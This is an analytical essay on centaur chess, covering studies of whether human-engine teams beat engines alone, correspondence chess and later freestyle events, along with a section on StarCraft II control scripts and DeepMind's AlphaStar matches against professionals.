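Regan compared the 850 PAL/CSS performances with 849 by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Half of the engine performances came from international computer events and half from CEGT, a group that runs long engine matches on home computers. Ranked by move match, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle entrants would have taken about half of these places. Ranked by average error or scaled error, they took slightly less than half, because the CEGT engines did much better on these measures than engines in other events.

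The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *What are humans still good for* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that human-machine pairs had played a striking share of the most accurate games of all time. That is true of move match but not of the error measures. A team can match more moves than an engine and still have a higher average error. A team that matches 60 moves in 100 and loses 0.10 on each of the rest has an average error of 0.04, while an engine that matches only 50 but loses 0.06 on each of the others has an average error of 0.03.

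The positions themselves explain part of this pattern. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) measured how forcing the games were. A position is forcing if only one move prevents a quick defeat or preserves an advantage. Strong players usually find that move, and missing it is a serious error. They calculated that a hypothetical player rated 3050 would choose the engine's first move 65.0% of the time in three freestyle finals and 59.5% of the time in games between engines of the same period. The freestyle positions alone would therefore raise this player's move match by 5.5 percentage points. Because their positions were more forcing, freestyle entrants' lead on move match overstates their skill, and their errors may look worse than they should.

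### Ratings calculated from the moves

To correct for the positions, Regan and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for the value of every reasonable move. It describes a player with two numbers, sensitivity (the ability to tell apart moves of nearly equal value) and consistency (the ability to avoid bad moves). The researchers fitted these numbers to the moves played in the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS events, in games among seven leading engines of 2007 and 2008, and in a 2013 engine championship, then converted the results to the Elo scale. The ranges in the table reflect measurement error of two standard deviations either way.

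| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The freestyle finalists played 121 points better than the engines of their time, or 56 points better without the moves after move 60. So more than half of the difference came from the later moves of long games, which the engines played far more often. The engines may have handled long endings badly, which a human partner could have corrected, as Dagh Nielsen did when he looked for pawn endings that Rybka misjudged. The time limits may also have hurt the engines, which had three hours for the first 60 moves and only 20 minutes plus small bonuses for the rest.

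These ratings are less exact than they look. Regan had calibrated an earlier version of the model on human players rated up to about 2700, so a figure above 3000 extrapolates well beyond those players. By that version's conversion formula, the 121-point gap amounts to less than a hundredth of a pawn per move.

### What a later engine can judge

Grading moves with an engine makes it possible to compare players who never met, and it judges every move instead of only the result. But Stockfish at depth 19 plays at a strength of about 2700, so Regan was grading stronger players with a weaker one. He compared the engine to a net that can show how densely particles fill the water even though most of them slip through. The method is fair for averages over thousands of moves, as long as the engine misses equally much in both groups. It is less reliable for individual moves, because a better move that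 the engine misses counts as an error. Mission Control's 32 processors reached a depth of about 21 on average, according to Nickel, though engines count depth differently.

Rating games with an engine can also favour teams that used a related one. Regan's first study, in 2010, used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish in 2013 to remove this possible bias, but the 2014 ratings in the table came from Rybka 3 again. Rybka dominated the freestyle finals, and ChessBase linked three of the ten finalists in the eighth to the Rybka team. In the comparison group, Rybka was only one of seven engines, so the bias could account for some of the 121 points.

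Engine analysis also gives no credit for choosing a move that suits a particular opponent. In 2005, ZackS made Dobrov misplace his queen with a move that almost no engine recommended, and the analysis would probably count that move as a miss. The analysis also starts too early to isolate decisions made during the game. Regan normally skips only the first eight moves, but a freestyle team might play twenty moves that it had spent weeks checking at home.

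### The unequal computers

The engines that Regan and colleagues rated for 2007 and 2008 ran on one processor core each, while freestyle entrants could use any computers they owned or could borrow. In the fifth final, the Czech team had no four-core machine but used about eight smaller computers, and Nickel borrowed an eight-core workstation. A faster computer searches deeper in the same time and makes better moves without human help. The engines had more time, two hours for 40 moves compared with an hour plus bonuses in the freestyle finals, but nobody has worked out how far this made up for their slower hardware.

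The freestyle group also included many engines that played without human help, so Regan's 850 performances mix centaurs with unaided programs. This mixture could hide a human contribution, or make the work of expensive machines look like one. To measure synergy, Regan would have needed games in which each team's own engine played the same event alone, on the same computers and with the same time, but no such games existed.

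The forcing character of the games is better evidence of human influence, because faster computers do not obviously produce it. The engines of 2013 were much stronger than those of 2007, yet their games were even less forcing, with a projected move match of 57.1% for the 3050 player. Regan and colleagues concluded that human oversight drove games to earlier crises than engines reached on their own. Some of this happened before play began. Nickel counted 24 Sicilian Defences, often a sharp opening, among the 45 games of the sixth final. Regan's 2014 conference slides, *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, describe the freestyle teams as "Forcing but good teamwork". The ratings are weaker evidence of good teamwork than the projections are of forcing play.

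### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied the players instead of the moves. They collected data from every official centaur and engine tournament held by 2017, which came from the PAL/CSS series and two other organisers. They identified the entrants, many of whom had used aliases, kept the 112 who belonged to FIDE, and added their ordinary tournament games since 2000. In the engine tournaments, programs played on their own after a person had selected the engine, tuned its settings and prepared its databases.

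The researchers estimated how each player's rating affected the chances of a win, draw or loss, holding constant the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the time limit and other factors. The table gives these effects as percentage-point changes. The chess-skill rows compare players 183 rating points apart, which is one standard deviation.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
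| Games in the main regressions | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| More chess skill: chance of winning | +22 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More chess skill: chance of losing | −16 | About −2 | No clear effect |
| More skill with engines | Not applicable | +7.6 to winning | −8.4 to losing |

Chess skill almost stopped predicting results once players had engines. Krakowski and colleagues called the remaining effect on losses negligible, but they stated it per rating point. Over 400 points, roughly the gap between a player rated 2100 and a typical grandmaster, their coefficient implies that the odds of losing instead of drawing fall by about 30%. Strong players therefore kept a small defensive advantage but won no more often.

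The engine's rating did not predict results either. The researchers argued that a top program gave nobody a lasting advantage because anyone could get one free or for about $60. Their Bayesian analysis, which could provide evidence that an effect was absent instead of merely failing to detect one, strongly favoured the absence of any substantial effect of either chess skill or engine strength. For the engine tournaments, this result rests on very few games.

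A player's record in earlier centaur or engine tournaments did predict results, and the researchers treated it as a separate skill at working with engines. A one-standard-deviation advantage in this skill raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, about a third of the effect of chess skill in ordinary chess. The number of earlier games did not explain this, so the record measured more than experience. Players who had used a wider range of engines also lost fewer centaur games. That result is useful because the number of engines, unlike a rating, is not based on past scores.

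Past results still reflect everything a player brings to each event, including a fast computer, good teammates and a well-maintained opening book. The researchers controlled for team size but not for computer speed, so some of the apparent skill may come from equipment. Nielsen, for example, borrowed a powerful machine from Rajlich for two finals, which would have raised his measured skill.

### Was the new skill unrelated to chess?

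Krakowski and colleagues also tested whether better chess players worked better with engines. They found no relationship in centaur games. In engine games, an extra 100 points of chess rating was associated with an engine-chess rating about 6 points lower, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

These estimates compare each player with the same player at other times. They indicate that improving at chess did not make people better centaurs, but they do not directly compare grandmasters with amateurs. The tournament winners are more informative on that comparison. The researchers found the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 winners in their sample. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and those ratings averaged 1994, below the level that American players call expert.

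Selection could produce the same pattern. Titled players entered the PAL/CSS events free, and some were probably trying engine-assisted chess for the first time, while amateurs had little reason to enter unless they had experience with engines. Weaker chess players among the entrants would then tend to know engines better, even if chess skill and engine skill were unrelated among chess players in general. Grandmasters' better chess would make up for their having less practice with engines, so ratings would seem not to matter.

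Krakowski and colleagues checked for selection by comparing average ratings. In 2005 the centaur players averaged 2462 and the conventional players 2487, so the centaur players were not much weaker at the start. By 2014 the centaur average had fallen to 1928. The researchers thought that strong players had left because their skill no longer helped them, which would mean that engines caused the decline and it was not a flaw in the sample. Their main findings also held for 2005 to 2008 alone. But everyone in the sample had entered a centaur or engine tournament at some point, so these averages don't cover people who never did.

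Chess rating had no significant effect on winning (p = 0.79) even in the regression that also included skill with engines. If inexperience with engines had been hiding the value of chess skill, the effect should have appeared there. The measure of engine skill is rough, and chess ability might matter more among equally experienced centaurs than these data can show, but selection alone is unlikely to explain the result.

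### Human strategy and machine tactics

Kasparov, as Krakowski and colleagues quote him, later wrote that human strategic guidance combined with a computer's tactical acuity was "overwhelming" in 2005. He was claiming both that teams beat engines and that this combination was the reason. Regan's ratings moderately support the first claim, since finalists in 2007 and 2008 played better than engines on modest computers, but how much of that margin came from people is unknown.

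The games give less support to the explanation that humans supplied strategic understanding the engines lacked. A grandmaster usually understands plans and positions far better than a club player, so if the explanation were right, higher-rated players should have won more centaur games. Superior chess strategy did not decide who won. A weak effect of strategy might be hidden, because an Elo rating combines strategic understanding with calculation. It may also be that a little chess knowledge is enough when an engine checks every idea, and that more adds nothing.

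In 2013 Marginal Revolution listed four things a person could add: steering the search towards promising lines, noticing where programs disagree, managing the clock and setting traps in the opponent's opening book. Steering the search draws on chess judgement, but the other three depend mostly on knowing how programs behave. Ciancarini and Pareschi similarly interpreted the results as a shift towards selecting, configuring and supervising engines. Nobody has observed these decisions directly, and Krakowski and colleagues found no source explaining exactly how people added value in engine tournaments, which competitors had good reason not to reveal.

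Choosing which kind of position to seek is still strategy, and freestyle players did it constantly. Carlin led Mission Control into a sharp line where it would run out of stored opening moves and reply too quickly. This required knowledge of how engines handled the end of their opening books, which chess ratings don't measure.

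## What happens to strategy when a machine does the execution, 2011 to 2019

Designers of real-time strategy games choose each unit's price and damage with human players in mind. A program that controls units far better than any person changes what each unit is worth, and therefore which plans make sense. Hobbyists demonstrated this in StarCraft II in 2011, and the AI company DeepMind did so on a much larger scale in 2019.

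### A hundred zerglings against twenty siege tanks

A siege tank is a Terran vehicle that can anchor itself to the ground and fire heavy shells over a long distance. PC Gamer's *SC2 Week* calls deployed tanks overpowering against Zerg swarms and other grouped units, because a shell also hurts everything close to its target, an effect players call splash damage. According to *About balance patch*, a post on Blizzard's forum, a shell does full damage within 0.47 of a map unit, half within 0.78 and a quarter within 1.25. *In detail tank buff numbers* reports that one shell kills a zergling in the full-damage zone, but killing one in the half-damage zone takes two.

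A shell that lands in a tight pack and hits one zergling at the centre, two in the half-damage zone and five in the quarter-damage zone does 1 + 1 + 1.25 = 3.25 zerglings' worth of damage. The same shell kills only one zergling if its target is running alone. At those rates, twenty tanks need about 31 shells, or less than two volleys, to destroy a hundred packed zerglings, but a hundred shells, or five volleys, if every zergling runs alone. The extra volleys give the zerglings time to reach the tanks, which cannot fire their siege guns at enemies right beside them.

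In April 2011 two players, Gadd and Blid, wrote a script called Automaton 2000 that kept the zerglings apart. In *Automaton 2000 micro bot*, they reported that 100 zerglings destroyed 20 spread-out siege tanks and 19 zerglings survived. Whenever a tank began to aim, the script treated the closest zergling as the target and moved the others away before the shell landed. When Gadd and Blid changed the tanks to prefer zerglings with many others around them, the script adjusted for that. It ran at about 8,000 actions per minute, about 27 times the rate of a professional playing at 300.

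Their post gives no figures for the same attack without the script, but an earlier test makes a similar comparison at human speed. In *Roach micro vs tanks*, a Zerg player in September 2010 sent roaches, sturdy ground units, against five to nine tanks, with three roaches for each tank. When the roaches attacked as one group, they lost every fight except the first, in which they happened to spread out on the way. The player then used a few clicks before each battle to send some roaches ahead, well separated, to draw the first shots. With this preparation the roaches beat five, six and seven tanks and lost narrowly to eight and nine.

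Readers on Team Liquid argued over whether the script was cheating. Some suspected it read each tank's target from the game's code, but Gadd and Blid said it only predicted the target, and another reader pointed out that a player could learn the targeting rule by experiment. A person still could not act on it in time. Several readers thought people might come close to the script's other trick, in which 20 marines killed 40 banelings, Zerg units that explode on contact, without losing a marine. Kotaku's *How To Play StarCraft On A Completely Different Level* shows how the Korean professional Innovation split 30 marines against 25 banelings, though a few banelings would normally have been enough to crush them.

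How well marines fare against banelings therefore depends on whether a beginner, Innovation or a script controls them. One reader suggested capping the script's actions to find out how much speed each trick required. DeepMind later ran a similar experiment on AlphaStar, a program that played whole matches.

### AlphaStar against two professionals

AlphaStar, a neural network, played without human direction, but its matches show which plans work when control is nearly perfect. It first learned to imitate recorded human games. Many versions of it then played one another in a league for 14 days, and DeepMind chose each version's opponents so that it faced a wide range of strategies.

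In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the German professional TLO 5–0, then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. Both men played Protoss, as AlphaStar did. MaNa usually played Protoss and was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg. A different version of the program played each game, so a player who noticed a weakness in one game could not exploit it in the next, as Shamus (2019) pointed out in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*.

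In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind attributed the program's wins over TLO and MaNa to better decisions about the economy and the fighting, not to clicking speed. It reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

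Those bursts started the dispute over fairness. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game, MaNa had the higher five-second peak, at 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when most of its actions were precise commands.

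Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 APM, and Korzekwa could not confidently identify any above 450. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. At 500 APM, a player gives about 42 orders in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 at the professionals' usual peaks. Korzekwa was not an expert player and sorted combat from other activity by eye, so the human figures are approximate, but the difference is large enough to matter.

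AlphaStar had another advantage in these games because it received information about every visible unit on the map at once. It could not see through the fog of war, but it never had to move its view, so it could direct fights in distant places at the same time.

### How Stalkers beat Immortals

Gadd and Blid had planned to demonstrate Stalkers next. The Stalker is a Protoss walker with a moderate-range gun and an upgrade that lets it "blink", or teleport a short distance, every few seconds. Players usually counter a large group of Stalkers with Immortals, slower walkers whose guns do extra damage to armoured targets. Several versions of AlphaStar massed Stalkers anyway, and one of them beat MaNa's Immortals in December.

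Precise control makes this possible because a unit shoots just as hard when it is almost dead. If ten Stalkers stand and fight an army that can kill one of them each second, ten fire during the first second, nine during the second, and so on, for a total of 55 Stalker-seconds of fire. If each Stalker instead blinks behind the others just before it would die, and loses one second of firing before it resumes, the enemy still needs ten seconds to wear them all down, but the Stalkers deliver about 90 Stalker-seconds of fire. That would outweigh a 50% advantage for the Immortals. All ten Stalkers can then leave and recharge their shields.

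Good human players also blink damaged Stalkers out of danger, but they have to select each one in the crowd, blink it to the right place and send it back to fight. They manage this for some of their Stalkers in one battle, while AlphaStar did it for many at once and attacked from several sides.

MaNa won the only live game, which DeepMind broadcast with the January announcement. This version of AlphaStar had to move a camera as people do. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a Team Liquid report, it also relied on Stalkers, and MaNa beat it with careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals. Immortals are the usual counter to Stalkers, and they worked again here. The camera was not the only difference from the versions that had beaten him, because the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long. Korzekwa noted that versions with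 that much training lost 94% of their league games against the ones that had beaten MaNa. MaNa also found that the new version responded badly when he kept harassing its base.

### Playing under human limits

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes DeepMind's next test, which had stricter limits. The program could take about 22 actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera to target enemy units, and played with delays from the network and its own processing. A professional player approved the conditions, and TLO co-wrote the paper. The limit works out to about 264 actions a minute, but it was more generous than the same limit would be for a person, because a single AlphaStar action specified the order, the units and the target, which may take a person two or three actions.

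The paper compares effective actions per minute, a measure intended to exclude useless clicks.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, highest | Humans, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's averages were slightly higher than the human ones and its peaks much lower. However, a human peak of 4,166 actions per minute (APM) cannot consist of separate decisions, since that would be 69 every second. Players reach such figures by holding down a key to order a row of identical units. The dispute was about who was faster in battle, which the table does not show. Korzekwa's analysis of ladder games that players believed were against AlphaStar is more informative. The program's peaks in those games reached only about 380 APM and did not occur during combat.

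AlphaStar played these games anonymously on the public European ladder. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* places it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, or about 135 people. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, estimated in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) that 50 to 100 players in the world could still beat it.

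This was an impressive result for a program playing at roughly human speed, but it fell short of the earlier 5–0 victories over professionals. Some of its mistakes were unlike those of good players. Korzekwa described games in which the presumed AlphaStar trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck to a failing plan.

### Did it win by making better decisions?

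DeepMind's explanation of the December victories has some support. TLO said AlphaStar had used strategies he had not thought of. AlphaStar also trained more workers than professionals considered worthwhile, which any player could copy without unusual speed. In the discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a Team Liquid user disputed the view that AlphaStar won by clicking on everything at once, and wrote that it was much better than people at judging when it would win a battle.

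The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the program under different action limits and rated them against other programs. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 Elo points, from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating by 395. Removing the limit altogether also lowered the rating, by 148 points, which would reduce the expected score against an equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.30. The researchers suggested that a program with unlimited actions spends its training perfecting control of its units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

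This suggests that AlphaStar did not need great speed to play well. But the experiment used one map, one pairing of races and a shortened training run, and a fully trained program without limits might have been stronger. It also included no human opponents, so it can't show how much the bursts helped against MaNa, who could not match them.

Whether a decision was good also depended on execution. Shamus, drawing on an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, described AlphaStar attacking uphill through a narrow passage with a poorly chosen army and still winning because of its bursts of speed. If so, the attack was a sound decision for AlphaStar, though it would have been a blunder for MaNa. Players deciding whether to attack have to consider how well they can control their army, so better judgement and better control are not entirely separate causes of AlphaStar's wins.

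The same dependence made strategy hard to learn. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it can't yet control them. It then gives up on aircraft before finding out how good they are. To prevent this, the researchers took build orders from human games, the sequences in which players put up buildings and train units, and rewarded AlphaStar for following them. Much of its strategic range therefore began with human play. When trained without any human data, it rated 149, below the game's "very easy" computer opponent at 418.

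Superhuman control probably accounts for a good part of the 10–0 score, but the ladder results show that AlphaStar would have been a very strong player without it.

### Planning for a perfect executor

If a person chose the plan and a program carried it out at least as well as AlphaStar did in December 2018, the balance between units might change. One of Shamus's readers argued that if two units are equally good when the best humans control them, one will probably be better under perfect control, so some combination of units is likely to become far too strong. Another noted that AlphaStar's training opponents had the same control as it did. Its frequent use of Stalkers was therefore not just a way to exploit slow humans, and it suggests which armies people might choose if both sides had such a program.

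Simpler programs show the same effect. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *StarCraft AI bots*, a bot developer explains that most Terran units can shoot and retreat, and that a bot can control each unit separately as it does so. Terran bots therefore usually overpower Protoss and Zerg bots if they survive the early game. Zerg depends more on surrounding the enemy and attacking from the flanks, which is harder to program, so the choice of race depends partly on what the program does well.

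Other plans stop working when a machine controls the opposing army. A line of siege tanks no longer holds ground against zerglings that never bunch up, and banelings do little against marines that always spread out. Feints and raids meant to overload an opponent also become weaker. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said he had realised how much his play relied on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". Much of a player's skill at planning against people may not help against a machine.

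Designers could adjust the units, but no single set of numbers would suit both kinds of player. Making shells more powerful would barely help tanks against perfectly separated zerglings, since each shell already kills its target. Tanks would have to fire faster or deal full damage over a wider area, and either change would make them overwhelming against Zerg players who control their units by hand. Players think Blizzard faced a milder version of this problem when it made StarCraft II. One argued in *Overkill is anti deathball* that the tank was weaker than in the first game, probably because units now clumped together and tanks fired faster and targeted more efficiently.

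The alternative is to limit the program, as DeepMind did. An assistant limited to 22 actions in five seconds could not save every Stalker in one battle while splitting zerglings in another. The player would have to decide which battle the assistant should prioritize, and the limit would have to be low enough for that choice to matter.

### Full-game programs since AlphaStar

Hobbyists still write StarCraft II bots that compete on a ladder. In the VersusAI newsletter entry *I lost to just 450 lines of code* (June 2025), a bot developer describes changing the bot after each defeat without making real progress, because the next opponent always beat it in a new way. Researchers have also used language models to carry out people's orders and to play by themselves. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) presents a benchmark for models that play the full game.

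## Whether a human still helps a chess engine, 2013 to 2026

After the PAL/CSS tournaments ended in 2008, chess engines kept getting much stronger, while the people who worked with them improved only slowly. In 2013, Tyler Cowen asked whether the human still made the engine play better. He had recently published *Average Is Over*, in which he discussed freestyle chess at length and described a person with a computer as stronger than the computer alone, provided the person knew what they were doing.

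### Cowen's doubt

In November 2013 Cowen reported on Marginal Revolution that users of RybkaForum, a site for engine enthusiasts, were debating whether humans had recently stopped helping engines. Where they agreed, they thought most of the human's advantages remained but took time to use. With a day for each move, a person could still improve on the engine. At ninety minutes a game, the best teams of humans and engines had been better than engines alone around 2008, but some participants thought humans no longer added anything at that speed. At a minute a game or less, humans had added nothing for years.

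Cowen expected most of the human's advantages to fade as engines improved. It gets harder to steer a search towards better moves, manage an engine's time or set traps in its opening book. Looking for positions where engines disagree might remain useful for longer, though a person would have to look ever deeper to find a serious disagreement and then decide which engine to trust. That choice was easier when programs had recognisable faults, such as Deep Blue's trouble with blocked pawns, and Cowen thought it would become harder as all engines approached perfection.

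Cowen described the end of this process with the economists' term "zero marginal product", meaning that the team would do just as well without the worker. The marginal product could even be negative, if human errors hurt the team more than human ideas helped it. He acknowledged that all of this needed more systematic testing.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

A partial test began three months later on InfinityChess, an online chess server. Thirty invited players met in a round robin with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they could play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. Nickel, who directed the tournament, published the results of the 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a lead of 53½ to 42½.

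Part of this lead came from the pairings, which gave the centaurs White in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%, a lead of roughly 30 rating points. Two equally strong sides would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening.

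The results also varied a great deal from one engine to another.

| Engine playing alone | Games against centaurs | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 44% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 31% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic, a private engine, on much more powerful computers than most of the field had. It scored exactly 50% in thirty games against centaurs. That is too few games to rule out a small benefit from human help, but the result suggests that better hardware could make up for the missing human.

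In 2014 a person could still find a winning move that engines misjudged, but could also easily miss it, as one game shows. Erdogan Günes, a centaur playing Black, had to choose between exchanging pieces and giving check with his queen. The check won, but only because of a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later, and several engines rated it as a draw. Günes trusted them, exchanged pieces and drew. His opponent, William Fuller, was running the Komodo engine while Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move, and saw that the check was strong.

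Nickel later ran the position on a four-core computer. Stockfish found the check after three minutes, Rybka 4, by then out of fashion, after five, and Komodo after seven. Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage. A player who had run several engines and noticed that their results differed might have won. Cowen expected this kind of human contribution to last longest.

### Zor wins in 2017

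In 2017 InfinityChess held the Ultimate Challenge, a larger event with $20,000 in prizes. About a third of the entrants planned to play as centaurs. An engine playing under the name Zor won, and the best centaur came third.

The margins were small. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, includes an unofficial performance list that Ozymandias compiled late in the event. In that list, the engines Zor and Soloman each had 11½ points from 20 games. The best centaur, Thomas_A_Anderson, had 11, and its rating was 11 points below Zor's. The German correspondence player Roland del Rio had used that name in 2014. Ozymandias put the share of draws at 89%. At that rate, luck alone typically moves a player's score over 20 games by about three quarters of a point, so a half-point gap is almost no evidence of who was stronger.

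Zor had also been lucky in its pairings. After 12 rounds, it was the only leading player to have met two opponents rated more than 200 points below it. The second opponent, playing Black, followed a losing line to move 26, four rounds after that line had first lost. The engine's owner had apparently not corrected its stored opening moves. A person who reviews the games between rounds can prevent this kind of loss, however strong the engine is.

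Some entrants played some games as centaurs and left the engine to play others alone, which allows a better comparison than the final ranking. Nine are listed with at least four games of each kind. Together they scored 47½ points from 94 games (51%) as centaurs and 43½ from 84 (52%) with the engine alone. Four of the nine had a higher performance rating as centaurs, and five had a higher one with the engine alone.

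These numbers show no sign that a human helped or hurt on average. They are rough, because players chose when to switch and Ozymandias found eight cases in which the server had recorded the wrong mode. He also competed, and counted some wins by disconnection or mouse slip as draws. Three of the five weakest entrants with at least 17 games were centaurs. One scored only 6 points out of 18, which is hard to do with a strong engine unless something else is going wrong.

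### Kasparov and Branwen

Kasparov (2017) still emphasised what people could contribute. In an article about his loss to Deep Blue, he recalled that the machine could examine 200 million positions a second and he could examine only two or three, yet they had "competed equally". He attributed this to the human ability to find useful patterns in a lifetime of experience, and called the brain "an unmatched analogy engine".

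That explains why a grandmaster could help an engine in the 1990s, when the machine spent most of its search on moves no good player would consider. The argument is weaker for 2017, because engines had become very selective themselves. The human was no longer the only one who could ignore almost every move, as Kasparov did through pattern recognition.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, argued in 2018 that the decline should have been obvious in advance. He reasoned that nothing prevented engines from improving, so the human would eventually become a "net liability". He thought the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade", and would have been shorter if researchers had taken computer chess seriously after Deep Blue or if the centaur tournaments had kept running. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, copied the argument from Reddit to the forum LessWrong.

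Branwen thought the stage when a human could still help the program had lasted a year at best in Go. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it lost one game because it badly misjudged a position, an error players called a delusion. A strong human partner might have noticed the mistake. Branwen judged that people were too far behind to help by the time a later version, Master, played Ke Jie in 2017. Another version soon surpassed Master.

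Branwen's estimate of a decade is reasonable for teams that included the best engines of the day. Zor won twelve years after the first PAL/CSS event in 2005, and centaurs last had a clear lead in 2014, nine years after that event. If the count starts with Althöfer, who was already running Dreihirn in 1985, the period in which some human could help some program lasted about thirty years.

In a separate essay, which The Algorithmic Bridge quotes, Branwen described four stages that a technology passes through: subhuman, human, "superhuman" and "ultrahuman". A superhuman technology beats the best person, but a person using it can still do better. At the ultrahuman stage, nobody can improve its results and people only get in the way. He expected chess to reach that stage between 2011 and 2020.

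The evidence from Go is less one-sided than Branwen's account suggests. After 2018, researchers trained a program that beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting its weaknesses, though ordinary people could easily beat the exploiter. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human in normal play and still have blind spots that a human would not share. Chess has similar cases, including puzzles that people can reason out but that are difficult for superhuman engines. For a centaur to benefit, such positions must come up in real games and the person must recognise them in time.

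### Why copying the engine is not enough

Many people reject the idea that a human partner can make an engine play worse. They argue that a centaur can always match the engine by playing its first choice, so a team with a sensible human should never do worse than the engine alone, or P(H+A) ≥ P(A) in the notation used earlier.

The argument is correct about what a team could do, but a human who always copies the engine contributes nothing. The human can contribute only by overruling the engine, without knowing in advance which of those decisions are mistakes. Suppose that overruling the engine gains 0.05 pawns when the human is right and loses 0.30 when the human is wrong. The human then has to be right six times in seven to break even. As engines improve, the possible gain shrinks towards zero, but a bad move loses as much as ever. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the human an "asymmetric error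 channel", with few chances left to improve the engine's choice and many to make it worse.

Copying moves by hand also takes time, which matters in timed games. According to Nickel, an engine playing alone makes its stored opening moves at once and collects the 15-second bonus for each, or five minutes over twenty moves. It then uses all of the opponent's thinking time to prepare its answer, and replies immediately if it predicted the opponent's move correctly. A person entering the moves loses a few seconds on each one, and more while deciding whether to trust the engine. Interrupting the search to look at another line may prevent the engine from finding the best move.

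A centaur can also drop a piece on the wrong square or misread the screen. In 2017, mouse slips were common enough that Ozymandias had to correct his list for them. A player who meant to copy every engine move would still make a few of these errors and would therefore do slightly worse than the engine.

A person who copies an engine's moves is only guaranteed to match the same engine on the same computer, and will lose ground to one running on a much faster computer. The 2014 results suggest that a human's best ideas add at most 20 or 30 rating points, and an owner may be able to get the same improvement by buying more processors.

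### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess removes most of these disadvantages. Players have days for each move, so they lose nothing by entering moves by hand, and they can check a doubtful idea overnight. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, which makes its tournaments the longest-running form of centaur chess. If humans can still help engines anywhere, it should be in these tournaments.

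Many of the best freestyle players also played correspondence chess. In the 2013 RybkaForum debate, participants said humans still helped at a speed of one day a move. In 2016 Tim, a contributor to a New York University mailing list, came to the same conclusion about correspondence time limits, citing "Better than an engine", a ChessBase article about the player Leonardo Ljubicic. These are the opinions of people who play or follow this kind of chess. They are well placed to know how they choose their moves, but they are likely to remember the times they improved on the engine's move better than the times they made it worse.

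Correspondence tournaments can't settle whether a human still helps an engine, because every entry has a human behind it and the results don't show what the engines would have scored alone. Some players may copy the engine every time, but nobody lists them separately. If one player does better than another, human choices may still matter, or the stronger player may have better computers or let them run for longer.

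Draws make a real difference between players hard to detect. Suppose a skilled human gives a team a 60–40 advantage in decisive games, and all other games are drawn. The table shows how small that advantage becomes when draws are counted, and how many games the team would need for its lead to exceed what luck could easily produce (two standard errors).

| Share of games drawn | Lead in rating points | Games needed |
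|---|---|---|
| 54%, centaur tournaments up to 2017 | 32 | about 220 |
| 67%, Freestyle Battle 2014 | 23 | about 300 |
| 89%, Ultimate Challenge 2017 | 8 | about 900 |
| 98%, hypothetical | 1 | 5,000 |

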